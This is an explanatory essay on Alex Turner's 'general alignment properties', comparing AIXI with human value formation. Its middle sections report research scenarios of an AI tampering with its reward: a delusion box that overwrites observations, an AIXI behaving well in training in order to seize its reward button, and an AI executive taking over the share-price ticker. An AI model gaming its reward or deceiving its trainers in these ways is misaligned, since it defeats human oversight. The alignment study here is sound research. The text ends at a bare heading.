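# Alex Turner's "general alignment properties": comparing how humans and designed agents come to have values

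## What Turner proposed: comparing AIXI with the human genome

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial agents that pursue the goals their designers intend. A general alignment property is a feature of an agent that would interest many people working on that problem, whatever goal each of them has in mind. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, proposed the idea in August 2022 in a short post titled "General alignment properties". Turner compares two ways of producing an intelligent agent: AIXI, a mathematical ideal devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, and the human genome. The resulting agents want different things, but Turner is interested in more basic differences, such as whether they can care about anything outside their own observations.

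The post is the third of twelve in *Shard Theory* (2022), a sequence by Quintin Pope, Turner, Charles Foster and Logan Smith on how learning produces values. It is a few hundred words long and received two comments on the Alignment Forum, where it appeared. Most of the case for making this kind of comparison at all is in the sequence's opening post, which Turner and Pope published in July 2022, and in the 42 comments on it.

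### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. It interacts with its environment in cycles. In cycle *k* the agent performs an action *a*ₖ, and the environment returns an observation *o*ₖ, such as a camera image, together with a reward *r*ₖ. Rewards can be sparse: a chess-playing agent might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment. The agent lives for *m* cycles and starts with essentially no knowledge of its surroundings. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the rule for its choices in one line. If *e*ₖ stands for the observation and reward of cycle *k* taken together, and the subscript 1:*m* for everything from the first cycle to the last, the rule is:

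$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \left( r_k + \cdots + r_m \right) \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a computer program that serves as a hypothesis about the world. *U* is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The condition under the last sum admits only programs that, with the agent's actions as input, print exactly the sequence of observations and rewards in question. AIXI learns by eliminating programs that get any past observation wrong. The length of a program in bits is ℓ(*q*), and each extra bit halves the hypothesis's weight, which is a numerical form of Occam's razor. A program of 20 bits weighs about a thousandth as much as one of 10.

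The total reward from the present cycle to the end of the agent's life is to the left of the weights, and further left is the chain of alternating sums and maxima. Each sum averages over what the environment might return, each maximum picks the best action available at that point, and the outermost "arg max" gives the action itself instead of its value. The sums and maxima must alternate in time order because the agent sees the result of each cycle before it chooses its next action.

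Suppose AIXI is in its last cycle and only two programs still fit its history, one of 10 bits and one of 12, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Action A earns a reward of 1 if the shorter program is right, action B earns 3 if the longer one is right, and each earns nothing otherwise. The expected reward is 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B, so AIXI picks A. If an earlier observation had contradicted the shorter program, AIXI would pick B.

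Hutter's longer *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* arrives at the same agent in two stages. It starts with an agent that knows the true probabilities of its environment and only has to plan. It then replaces those probabilities with the length-weighted mixture of all programs, which converges to them as the agent gains experience. The chess example also shows why the formula adds up reward over a whole lifetime. Nearly every chess move earns nothing, so an agent that maximised only its next reward would play very badly.

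Nobody can run AIXI, because its sum ranges over all programs and a computer can only approach the answer in the limit, without ever being sure of having reached it. AIXItl, which limits running time and program length, is still intractable, although a rougher approximation learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker from scratch. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report with Hutter among its authors, treat AIXI as the best understood theoretical limit of machine intelligence. No other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with the weights above, though AIXI does not collect the most reward in every environment. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not by itself tell anyone how to build a combustion engine.

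For Turner, the important feature of Hutter's formula is that the goal enters through the input, as a reward number that arrives with the camera image. The formula uses only the output of a program *q*, even though *q* might contain a detailed simulation of a dog. Turner remarked in the comments that what Hutter called "reward" is really a utility function, a rule that assigns a score to each possible history of observations. One can substitute another such rule without changing the rest of the formula.

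### The genome, and what makes a property "general"

Turner treats both AIXI and the genome as agent-specification procedures, or processes that determine what an agent will do. Giving AIXI a utility function and connecting it to an environment produces a policy, which is a rule that specifies the agent's action after any given history (ties can be broken at random). A genome in an embryo, in the world as it is, produces a person, who also has a policy.

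The parallel is loose. AIXI's designers write its goal down, but nobody has found a part of the genome that specifies caring about friends or dogs, and Turner argues elsewhere in the sequence that there could hardly be one. A person's values come from the genome and childhood experience together. This difference is arguably the reason to make the comparison, since people end up with the kind of goals that AIXI's designers have trouble writing down.

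Turner calls a property "general" if a range of real agents trying to solve alignment would find it interesting. In *General Alignment Properties*, a short index entry on the forum LessWrong, Turner, writing as TurnTrout, refers to "a range of principals", where a principal is a party on whose behalf an agent acts. Valuing chairs is not a general property of an AI, because it matters only to people with views about chairs. The ability to value physical objects at all is general, because it matters both to someone who wants chairs and to someone who wants human welfare.

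The August post names four such properties:

- **Valuing latent objects.** An agent may care for their own sake about things it infers from its observations, such as dogs, or only about the observations.
- **Navigating ontological shifts.** An agent may keep its goals when the basic categories in which it describes the world change, or lose track of them.
- **Reflective reasoning, or embeddedness.** An agent may reason correctly about itself as a part of the world that the world can alter, or fail to.
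- **Pairwise misalignment.** Two agents from slightly different designs may serve each other's values well or badly.

The index entry rephrases the first three as questions and omits the fourth, which Turner sketched in the post and promised to write about separately. The post never uses the word "wireheading", the usual term for an agent seizing control of its reward signal instead of doing what the signal was meant to track. Turner writes only about valuing latent objects, which overlaps with wireheading but isn't the same.

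The properties are also distinct from capability. AIXI has the highest possible score on the measure of intelligence that Genewein and colleagues describe, yet Turner finds it lacking in the first three properties. The distinction is not perfectly clean, since an agent that cannot reason about its own place in the world will also make mistakes that reduce its reward. Nor does having the properties make an agent aligned with anyone in particular. A machine could want as much diamond as possible, keep wanting it whatever physics it learns, understand its own situation, and come out much the same under small changes of design. It would have every property on the list, but none of them would protect people whose land or carbon it could use. It may well be more dangerous than a machine that loses its goal when its understanding of physics changes. This reading fits Turner's stated aim, a mastery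 of alignment that would let a designer produce an AI that makes diamonds, one that presses green buttons forever, or one with humane purposes. A designer would need the properties to make a chosen goal last, but they don't determine which goal to choose.

### Humans as evidence

Why look to humans for any of this? The July post starts from an article on the site Arbital, where the alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky posed a deliberately simplified problem: describe a program, with unlimited computing power, that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond has a crisp physical definition (carbon atoms, each with bonds to four others), so the puzzle seems to set aside the vagueness of human values. Yudkowsky's suggestions for attacking it involved variants of AIXI. Turner had once found this a sensible simplification and came to think it skipped a step. In Turner's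 analogy, a person who has lost a phone gets the advice to search at one exact latitude and longitude. The phone could be there, but nobody has offered a reason to look there first. Turner, who wrote the post and credits Pope with the underlying habit of thought, proposes looking somewhere else. Laid out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Some humans have the properties in question. They care about diamonds, or dogs, or friends, which are all things in the world.
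2. These people exist, so some real process produced their caring. No such guarantee exists for an AIXI that values diamonds.
3. The first artificial general intelligence will come to its values in a way that resembles human learning within a lifetime far more than it resembles anything one could do to AIXI.
4. Researchers should therefore study the human process.

Much of the argument's persuasiveness comes from a thought experiment. An alien visits and mentions that its species dealt with alignment some time ago. It built "protein computers" and trained them by something like deep reinforcement learning, perhaps with crude rewards tied to the senses, such as a circuit that fires on a certain carbohydrate. Some of the computers ended up with human values. The alien has forgotten the details and cannot promise that the method works at higher intelligence, but it leaves behind a few billion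 samples, which are human beings. Turner thinks many alignment researchers should then make it their top priority to find out how the aliens got so far. Turner admits in a footnote that the aliens intended to instil those values, whereas evolution had no intentions, but considers this irrelevant because the argument depends only on the computers' existence.

One commenter doubted that anybody values diamonds, as chemically defined, for their own sake, and argued that people want them as status goods because of a long marketing campaign. Turner replied that introspection revealed a weak attraction to owning diamonds, and that the post had claimed only that some people value them. This reply seems weak, since the attraction could easily be to status. That matters little, though, because a parent's love for a child would work equally well as an example, and another commenter pointed out that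 the diamond example was replaceable.

It is hard to deny that a mechanism exists, but it is less clear that anyone can find it. A different commenter compared the post to an announcement that nuclear forces hold a wealth of untapped energy, which is true, but the energy is untapped because nobody knows how to tap it. A defender replied that physicists have tried very hard to harness nuclear forces, while hardly anybody in alignment has made a comparable effort with human values. Turner grants that people may be too hard to understand, and in that case recommends returning to the problem after each major advance in machine learning.

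Turner's argument depends most on the premise that future AI will resemble humans more than it resembles AIXI. In the July post, Turner states this as an expectation and gives little argument for it. It gets some support from Genewein and colleagues, who have every reason to think well of AIXI but write that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. They also suggest that training a huge network to predict text amounts to a resource-limited approximation of the kind of prediction AIXI performs, and that adding explicit planning would follow the AIXI recipe. Both claims can be true, because this likeness concerns how a system forms beliefs, while Turner's premise concerns how it comes to want things. But even if future systems resemble people more than they resemble AIXI, they could still be very different from both, and the mechanism by which humans come to have values might not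 work in them. The objection that this mechanism will not scale to far more powerful minds is a version of this worry.

### Is AIXI a legitimate stand-in?

In the sharpest exchange under the July post, a commenter, Chris Leong, objected that a technique for making AIXItl value diamonds might well adapt to other architectures. Leong argued that it is clear enough how a change of ontology could break a specification of values, and that sometimes a researcher just needs any formalisation to play around with. Turner asked what evidence there was for singling out this particular investigation.

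Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, made the defence more precise. Gao wrote that AIXItl is a preliminary way of making the problem concrete, and that nobody expects real AI to look like it. Gao compared this to complexity theorists assuming a computer with infinite memory and ignoring constant factors. Gao added that humans do fit the framework, as the easy case in which simply searching the agent's hypotheses for the concept "diamond" happens to work. Turner rejected this last claim because, as far as Turner can tell, the genome contains no circuitry that scans the brain for thoughts of diamonds and rewards them, so human caring must arise some other way. In response to the comparison with complexity theory, Turner asked how anyone knows that substituting AIXI for real AI is harmless, or that the problem has a compact solution in AIXI's terms.

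Gao's analogy has a weakness. Complexity theory's idealisation is justified because its results about how running time grows roughly carry over to physical machines. AIXI lacks a comparable link to real systems, and Genewein and colleagues list the gap between the theory and deep learning as an open problem. After the discussion with Gao, Turner conceded in a note added to the post that there may be valid reasons to study the AIXI version of the problem, and said that the complaint was about Yudkowsky's jump to it as written.

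When reading frameworks for intelligent agents in general, the blogger nostalgebraist often wants to ask "are humans expressible in your framework?" and often finds that the answer is no. Such frameworks tend to exclude agents that are as capable as people and as well aligned with one another as people are. For example, people could deceive each other far more than they do, and a theory on which capable agents deceive whenever it benefits them doesn't easily explain why they don't. This is a fair test for a theory that claims to cover all agents, but a model built to isolate a single difficulty can fail it and still be useful.

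Turner's August post uses AIXI in this limited way. It includes a variant of AIXI designed to value diamonds, which loses its goal when its model of physics changes. One failing design is enough to prove that an agent can reason superbly and still lack a given property, and the July post acknowledges that spelling out a wrong guess can be instructive. To apply a *solution* from AIXI to a trained network, a researcher would need to know that the two share the relevant machinery, and neither Leong nor Gao offered evidence that they do.

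## Caring about real things, and still caring when beliefs about them change

Turner's first property is the ability to value latent objects, such as dogs, terminally (for their own sake). AIXI lacks it because a dog matters in its formula only by helping to predict rewards. If a living dog and a recording of one would produce the same inputs from now on, AIXI is indifferent between them. Replacing the reward with some other score for histories of observations would not change this.

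### What AIXI would do with control of its sensors

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined offering such an agent a "delusion box", a device that lets it overwrite its own observations. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) sets out their argument as it applies to agents that learn from reward. Suppose the highest possible reward is 1. If the box exists, using it gives that reward at every step, while acting without using it gives an average of *r*, which is less than 1. The agent gives probability *P* to the box's existence. Going for the box is then worth at least *P*, and leaving it alone is worth at most *rP* + (1 − *P*), which assumes perfect rewards if there is no box. If *r* is 0.8, the box is certain to look better once *P* exceeds five sixths, and an agent that explores its surroundings can push *P* as close to 1 as it likes.

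Hibbard notes that this is not a complete proof. But the argument doesn't depend on how the agent weighs its hypotheses, so a better theory of the world would only help it find the box sooner. A similar argument applies to agents that seek a goal they recognise from their observations.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a version that involves people. AIXI's programmers press a reward button whenever they like what it does, hoping it will work out what they want. Taking control of the button is a better strategy for AIXI than pleasing them, and AIXI might behave well throughout training to get the chance to do so.

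The word "wireheading" covers several things that can occur separately. One is having goals about observations. An agent that wants its camera to show dogs has this kind of goal even if it can't fool the camera and has to find real dogs.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses "reward tampering" to mean behaviour that inappropriately influences the process that produces the reward. An agent might rewrite the program that computes its reward or feed that program false information. The paper illustrates the second method with a small grid world in which an agent earns reward for each diamond it sees in a goal area. The agent can see only four squares at a time, and it can add fake diamonds to its view, which the paper likens to taping little pictures onto a camera lens. The agent scores highest by covering all four squares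 with fakes and then walking to the goal area. An agent could also tamper without valuing observations at all, as a student might alter a grade in the school's computer to spare a parent some worry.

Turner uses "wireheading" more narrowly than either, describing it in a discussion under the July post as a specific kind of "antecedent-computation-reinforcement chasing". On this view, a reward strengthens whatever computations came just before it, and an agent wireheads when it pursues that strengthening for its own sake. Someone who eats sweets because they taste good is not necessarily doing this.

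### Giving the agent a goal about its model of the world

A commenter on the July post, tailcalled, thought the first property was close to a solved problem. Tailcalled argued that model-based agents, which build an explicit model of the world and plan with it, can be made to value real objects and avoid wireheading with almost no extra work. Tailcalled cited Daniel Dewey's work on agents that learn what to value and Everitt and Hutter's research on reward tampering.

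AIXI scores a plan by how much reward it predicts the reward box will issue, so a plan to break open the box scores well. Dewey's agent instead uses its current evaluation to score each plan's predicted outcome, so a plan to replace that evaluation gets no credit for the high scores the replacement would give. Demski and Garrabrant remark that a reward-seeking agent works against each defence its designers try, whereas with Dewey's change the problem "vanishes".

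However, this change alone does not make the agent care about latent objects. If the present evaluation uses only the latest camera image, the agent still has a reason to tape pictures to the lens. Hibbard's proposal addresses this problem by having the agent first infer a model of its environment from everything it has done and seen, then compute utility from the state of that model.

More than a decade before Turner's post, Hibbard also used dogs as an example. The happiness of Hibbard's dogs is one of Hibbard's motives. They are out of sight and silent, probably resting in the kitchen, so Hibbard judges their happiness from a mental model. A film on television gives Hibbard false observations, but these update a model of a make-believe world and don't change the model of the dogs.

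The paper then describes a tiny agent of this kind. Its world has three on/off variables, two of which it can normally observe, and it scores a point whenever its action matches the third. It can also overwrite its own readings. The variables follow a fixed pattern, except that at each step there is a 1% chance of a random break. If the agent overwrote its readings, it would miss these breaks and lose track of the third variable, so it leaves its sensors alone. The result depends on that 1% chance, because in a fully predictable world the agent could learn the pattern once and then lose nothing by overwriting its readings. Hibbard gives two worked examples but no general proof.

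So tailcalled was right that a known design removes the incentive, but "model-based" is too broad a name for that design. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) gives AIXI as a good example of a model-based agent, but AIXI has an excellent model and values none of the things in it.

The utility function still has to be written down. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats this as the main drawback of agents that optimise the state of the world. Everitt and colleagues likewise say that their methods leave open how to specify a good reward function. Their fix based on the agent's beliefs works only if the function interprets those beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent may find a state of belief that the function wrongly scores as success.

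Learning the function from people has its own difficulties. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people want only more of the drug. An agent that has correctly located "value" in human preferences might hand out the drug to make those preferences easier to satisfy. Another participant in the thread made a similar point in reply to tailcalled, doubting that anyone knows how to make a model-based agent fill the world with diamonds, even with unlimited computing power.

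### Do people really value more than their experiences?

Turner's evidence for the human half of the comparison is that people generally care about things such as dogs. The post gives examples but no data, and some of the existing data fit the claim poorly. Everitt and colleagues list cases in which animals and people act directly on their own reward systems. Rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre pressed the button that activated it until they forgot to eat and sleep, and doctors have seen similar effects in patients with implanted electrodes. Hedonic drugs can work in much the same way. Everitt and colleagues also count virtual reality as a human attempt to fool the reward function by changing its inputs, though Hibbard's point about films seems a fair reply, since someone who enjoys a game in a headset usually knows that it isn't real.

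These cases show that people are vulnerable to tampering, but they can be vulnerable and still value real things. A parent with an addiction may neglect a child and despair over it, and that despair is hard to explain if the parent values only sensations. Most people who try cocaine also never become dependent on it. But "humans generally care about dogs" describes one of the things people value, and gives little evidence of how well their values would withstand a strong enough stimulus.

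The philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine is a more direct test. It would give users any experiences they like, indistinguishable from real ones, while they are connected. Nozick expected people to refuse to connect and concluded that they care about more than how life feels from the inside.

Later surveys weakened the inference. Felipe De Brigard told students that they had been living in such a machine all along and asked whether they wanted to leave. When the life outside was a prison sentence, most chose to stay. Students told nothing about that life split roughly in half, and even among those promised wealth outside, no clear majority chose to leave. Dan Weijers found that a large majority refused the machine in a version close to Nozick's, but that the majority disappeared when students chose for a stranger who had already spent equal time in both kinds of life.

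Turner does not cite this research, which suggests that much of the refusal in Nozick's version comes from attachment to the life one already has. Still, if people valued only experiences, hardly anyone would leave a pleasant simulation for an unknown reality, and about half of De Brigard's students said they would. Those who would stay may also be doing so for the sake of friends inside it. The surveys support Turner's claim that some people value latent objects, but they suggest that this is less universal than his post implies. What people say about an imaginary machine is also weak evidence about what they would do.

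### When the diamonds disappear from the theory

Even if a designer manages to give an agent a goal about the world, the goal must still survive the ontological shifts that come with further learning. Turner illustrates this second property with latent-diamond-AIXI (LDAIXI), an AIXI variant whose hypotheses are programs, each with a "work tape" that serves as its memory. LDAIXI searches the tapes of its 50 most probable hypotheses for diamonds represented as arrangements of atoms, and its utility is the amount of diamond it finds.

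The post does not specify how LDAIXI combines 50 different answers. The natural assumption is that it averages them, weighting each by the probability of its hypothesis. Suppose that in every atomic hypothesis, plan A produces 100 diamonds and plan B produces 10, and that in non-atomic hypotheses the search finds nothing, no matter what the agent does.

| Weight of atomic hypotheses within the top 50 | Utility of plan A | Utility of plan B | Choice |
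|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | A |
| 0.5 | 50 | 5 | A |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 | A |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Tie |

The scores shrink as LDAIXI loses confidence in atoms, but A stays ten times better than B as long as one atomic hypothesis remains in the top 50. When the last one drops out, every plan scores zero and LDAIXI stops making diamonds. It has made no mistake by its own standards, since it has updated correctly on its observations and any action is now optimal. A different rule would change when this happens. If LDAIXI consulted only its most probable hypothesis, for example, every plan would score zero as soon as a non-atomic theory became the most probable.

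The third row of the table is arguably as worrying as the last. Suppose there were also a plan C that would yield 150 diamonds if atomic physics were true and wreck the factory if it were not. At a weight of 0.01, C scores 1.5 and beats A, although LDAIXI is 99% sure that C ends in disaster. Non-atomic hypotheses contribute nothing to any plan's score, so the agent acts as if atomic physics were certain, even though it has almost ruled it out. Removing the limit of 50 would therefore be a poor fix. Some contrived atomic program would probably always fit the data, and LDAIXI would keep choosing plans as if that program were true.

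A change of model can also reverse a goal instead of erasing it. Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that is 90% confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One model might store this belief as (0.9, 0.1) and its successor as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first format would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world has changed. An agent that foresees this may avoid learning so that it can keep its old model. Everitt and colleagues show how to remove that incentive by designing the agent to plan as though it will always use its present model, but its preferences can still flip when the model changes.

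de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, had already given the problem a formal treatment. An ontological crisis occurs when an agent replaces the model that defines its goal and the goal has no clear meaning in the new one. De Blanc's example is an agent built to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms, and which then learns quantum physics.

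De Blanc's remedy is to translate states of the agent's new model into states of its old one, which its utility function *U* can score. A new state gets the score *U*(φ(state)), where φ is a map, possibly probabilistic, from new states to old ones. A computer search that uses only the models' structure, and not the names of their states, looks for the φ and the reverse map that make the two models' predictions about actions and observations match as closely as possible.

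The test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at one of the ends. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten runs, the search matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second cell with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. The new middle cell corresponded to each of the old middle cells with probability of about one half. The translated goal is still to stand at the right-hand end, as one would hope.

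The result is less clear for a goal in the interior. If the agent had wanted the old third cell, the translation would assign a value of 1 to the new fourth cell and about 0.5 to the middle one, and it is hard to say whether that is correct. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and is impractical for large ones. It also relies on the two models having similar structures, which is plausible for corridors but much less so for classical and quantum physics. De Blanc ends by suggesting that researchers find out how people reinterpret their values in such crises, which is almost what Turner proposes.

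### Sweetness, contraception and the easy case

Turner's human examples are physicists, who still care about their friends after learning quantum mechanics, and children, who still care about animals after learning that animals are made of cells. Gunnar Zarncke offered an explanation in a comment on the August post. People like sweet things because they have a detector for sweetness with a reward attached, and the detector stays the same when their understanding of sugar changes. LDAIXI could have the same stability if its designers based its reward on one or more diamond detectors.

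Turner replied that LDAIXI has no credit assignment, the process that determines which of a learning system's earlier computations a reward strengthens. A reward helps to form a person's values, whereas AIXI's so-called reward is already the agent's entire objective, and wiring it to a detector would not change that.

Zarncke is right that a detector would still work after a revolution in physics. De Blanc makes the same observation about AIXI, which avoids ontological crises because its possible inputs never change. But an AIXI that maximises the output of a diamond detector has the same problem as the agent with pictures taped to its lens. A goal tied to inputs is stable but easy to cheat. Tying it to the modelled world removes the reason to cheat, but then any change in the model can affect the goal. People seem to avoid the worst of both problems, but nobody has a detector for friends,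 so a detector alone can't explain how.

Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher who commented on the July post, doubted that people avoid it. Armstrong described an AI chief executive rewarded according to its company's share price. While the AI is weak, it makes the company more valuable, but once it is powerful, it takes over the ticker that reports the price. Armstrong compared this to contraception. People's earlier values seemed to be a bundle of having children and enjoying sex, and a new technology let them keep the enjoyment without the children. Most people today regard this as faithful to what mattered all along, but a survey before contraception would have produced very mixed answers. In Armstrong's view, people look back and call whatever values survived their "true values".

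Turner answered that the desires for sex and for children probably come from different past reinforcement, with no wireheading involved. This addresses the analogy to the ticker but not the point about hindsight. If the only test of whether values survived is the opinion of the people who hold them now, the values will nearly always pass. However, contraception is an odd example of an ontological shift, because it gave people a new option more than a new picture of what the world consists of. The hindsight objection also applies less to Turner's physicist, since one could list the physicist's friends before the first lecture on quantum mechanics and check afterwards whether the physicist still cares about them.

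Turner and Armstrong ended up closer to agreement than they began. Armstrong agreed that people "sorta-kinda maintain and adjust their values" when their models change, but doubted that the human way of doing so would extend to superintelligence. Turner wanted to learn the principles behind the human ability without copying it.

Leo Gao saw humans as the easy case. He thought that alignment needs an airtight solution, whereas humans have "the kludgiest, most naive solution that works often enough". Turner asked how Gao knew that, but Turner's own examples give Gao some support. Quantum mechanics changes what physicists believe friends are made of, yet "friend" remains a usable category, as "animal" does after people learn about cells. LDAIXI fails because its goal refers to the level of description that changes.

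A fairer human parallel might be someone who devotes their life to serving a god and then stops believing the god exists. Some find a related purpose, but others are lost for years, so these people adapt less reliably than the physicists. Demski and Garrabrant say they would like to explain what happens to values when the high level shifts radically.

Gao placed the whole difficulty somewhere between third and tenth on a list of urgent alignment problems. Turner expects the agents that people will actually train to care about *some* part of reality by default, and so does not regard this as a problem. Turner does take seriously the difficulty of getting an agent to care about a particular thing its designers have chosen, since they can supply only signals from outside and must predict which concepts inside the agent those signals will attach to.

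## Reasoning about oneself, and sensitivity to small changes in design

An agent may have to model itself, because its computer can break, its memory can change, and other agents can predict what it will do. Turner's third claim is that AIXI cannot reason correctly about any of this, whereas people learn to.

### Why AIXI has no picture of itself

AIXI's hypotheses are all programs, but no program can compute AIXI's own choices, so no hypothesis can contain an exact copy of the agent. Bensinger (2014) points out in *The Problem with AIXI* that limiting the agent's resources doesn't help. AIXItl considers only programs of up to *l* bits that run for at most *t* steps, but it needs about *t* × 2^*l* steps to try them all. If *t* is 1,000 and *l* is 20, AIXItl takes about a billion steps, far more than the thousand allowed for each hypothesis.

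The formula also assumes a fixed boundary between agent and world, which only actions, observations and rewards can cross. *Embedded Agency* compares this to someone playing a video game, who sees only the screen, affects the game only through the controller, and can't be modified by anything in the game. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) uses the same comparison.

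In the standard illustration, a robot running something close to AIXI could learn that anvils crush computers, and that one particular computer is inside its own body, without connecting that computer to its ability to choose. Bensinger suggests the robot might expect to keep seeing the laboratory after an anvil falls on it. If it had learned that its camera lens gets dirty, it might even expect to see the laboratory better.

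AIXI can still expect its observations to end, since a hypothesis may be a program that stops printing when the anvil lands. Hutter's formula counts only programs that print through the last cycle, so a program that stops early adds nothing to a plan's score, just as if it predicted no further reward. If rewards run from 0 to 1, AIXI will avoid whatever it thinks would stop its observations, but if the designers shift the range to run from −1 to 0, stopping becomes the best outcome. However, AIXI may have no reason to favour a program that stops when the anvil lands until the anvil has fallen, and by then it can no longer learn.

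Bensinger's post, a dialogue with an invented defender of AIXI, considers whether training could fill the gap. The defender proposes punishing AIXI as it nears a danger, such as a cliff edge, or making small, safe changes to its hardware, such as adding a magnet that slows its right arm. Bensinger replies that this covers only the dangers that trainers foresee. AIXI would also learn when the trainers press the punishment button, so it might go back to the cliff edge once they had left.

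A commenter offered a harder case for Bensinger, in which AIXI runs on several machines that share data, each in a different city. After losing one, AIXI could learn that a destroyed machine no longer observes or acts in its city. When another commenter asked why AIXI would care, the first replied that it would care if the loss set back its goals, and that otherwise even an agent that understood itself perfectly would have no reason to. That seems right, and it means that AIXI could learn to protect its machines from anvils if it had enough of them to lose one and keep running.

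People don't learn this entirely by reasoning either. A third commenter said that their children would have been maimed or killed long ago without constant supervision, and people born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly.

### What the human examples show

Turner's evidence is that people quickly learn rules about themselves, such as that anger will make them meaner to those around them, or that taking cocaine now will make them more likely to take it again. AIXI does lack this kind of self-knowledge. Hutter's formula takes the maximum at every later choice, so AIXI plans as if it will always choose well in future.

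Suppose a dose of cocaine today is worth 2 and a second dose tomorrow is worth −5. AIXI assumes it will abstain tomorrow, so it values today's dose at 2 and takes it. A person who expects to give in tomorrow with probability 0.8 values today's dose at 2 + 0.8 × (−5) = −2 and refuses it. AIXI could reach the same answer only by treating the drug as something outside itself that sometimes overrides its commands.

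But someone can follow the cocaine rule without knowing how a brain makes decisions, by noticing a pattern in their own behaviour as they might in a friend's. *Embedded Agency* treats reasoning about one's future self as a special case of reasoning about oneself. An agent inside the world must also cope with being too small to model it fully, and with the possibility that the world contains copies of the agent.

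Reasoning about oneself can cause trouble even in a simple choice. Suppose an agent that wants money can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar note. If it knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the ten, it assigns zero probability to taking the five, so calculating what to expect if it took the five means dividing by zero.

An agent that reasons by proof can do worse. *Embedded Agency* describes one that takes the five if it can prove that the five pays more, and otherwise takes the ten. In formal logic, "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is true of any agent that doesn't take the ten. A proof of that sentence would make the agent take the five, which would make the sentence true. Löb's theorem implies that, because a proof would make the sentence true in this way, a proof exists. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the five.

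People easily take the ten. This is arguably better evidence for Turner's view than the cocaine rule, because it involves reasoning about a choice while making it. But nobody has a full theory of what people are doing right, so the human example explains little so far.

### Universal agents that model themselves

Later versions of AIXI remove some of these limits. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI alignment, gave both the agent and its hypotheses access to a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult it. It answers at random where a definite answer would create a paradox. The agent then belongs to its own set of hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, but it still requires unlimited computing power, so it doesn't show how an agent would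 reason about improving itself.

They also analyse a simpler repair, "joint AIXI", which predicts its actions and observations as a single sequence. One of their test worlds only returns the agent's last action as its reward. They prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictions never settle on this obvious rule. Rescaling the predictions so that their probabilities add up to one solves the problem in every world without randomness. The problem sequences are worst cases, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose one.

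Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) go further in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which Hutter also co-authored. Each of their agents' hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent, so what an agent learns about itself can tell it about others. They consider two copies of an AI playing the prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. An agent that knows it faces a copy can take its own choice as evidence of the copy's choice, and so cooperate. (Causal decision theorists would object that the choice has no effect on the copy.) The agents' preference for short programs encourages such reasoning, because a universe of similar agents takes fewer bits to describe.

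Turner is therefore right about AIXI as Hutter defined it, but the failure does not extend to every agent built on the same principles.

### Two agents from nearly the same design

Turner's fourth property is how badly two agents serve each other's values when their designers give them slightly different reward functions, utility functions or inductive biases (built-in tendencies to favour some explanations over others). Turner promised a separate post on this question, but it does not seem to have appeared, and the August post gives no way to measure how badly the agents serve each other's values.

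One possible measure, offered here only as an illustration, is the share of agent A's achievable value that A loses when agent B's preferred policy is carried out:

$$L = \frac{V_A(\pi_A) - V_A(\pi_B)}{V_A(\pi_A) - V_A(\pi_0)}$$

*V*_A is the value A places on the results of a policy, π_A and π_B are the policies A and B prefer, and π₀ is a baseline, such as neither agent doing anything. A score of 0 means B's policy suits A perfectly, and 1 means A gains nothing over the baseline.

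Suppose 100 hectares of bare land can be turned into woodland or meadow. A gives each hectare of woodland 6 points and each hectare of meadow 4, while B does the reverse. A would plant only woodland, which it values at 600 points. B would plant only meadow, which A values at 400 points.

| Version of the case | A's value under A's plan | A's value under B's plan | Baseline | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
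| Bare land is worth nothing | 600 | 400 | 0 | 33% |
| Left alone, the land becomes half woodland, half meadow | 600 | 400 | 500 | 200% |
| B controls 10 hectares and A controls 90 | 600 | 580 | 0 | 3% |
| Points depend on the square root of each area | 72.1 | 66.6 | 0 | 8% |

The loss can exceed 100% because B may leave A worse off than if neither had acted. In the last row, each agent wants some of both habitats, so their plans are more similar and A loses much less.

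The answer also depends on which agent's values we use. Suppose agent C gives meadow 10 points per hectare and woodland none. With bare land as the baseline, A loses a third of its value under C's plan, but C loses all of its value under A's plan.

Two agents that want the same thing can also disagree because their inductive biases differ. In the earlier example of AIXI's last cycle, a 10-bit program outweighed a 12-bit one and decided the action. On a different universal Turing machine, the first program might be 13 bits long, and AIXI would then choose the other action. More observations could settle that disagreement, unlike one about whether woodland is worth more than meadow.

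### When a small difference becomes a disaster

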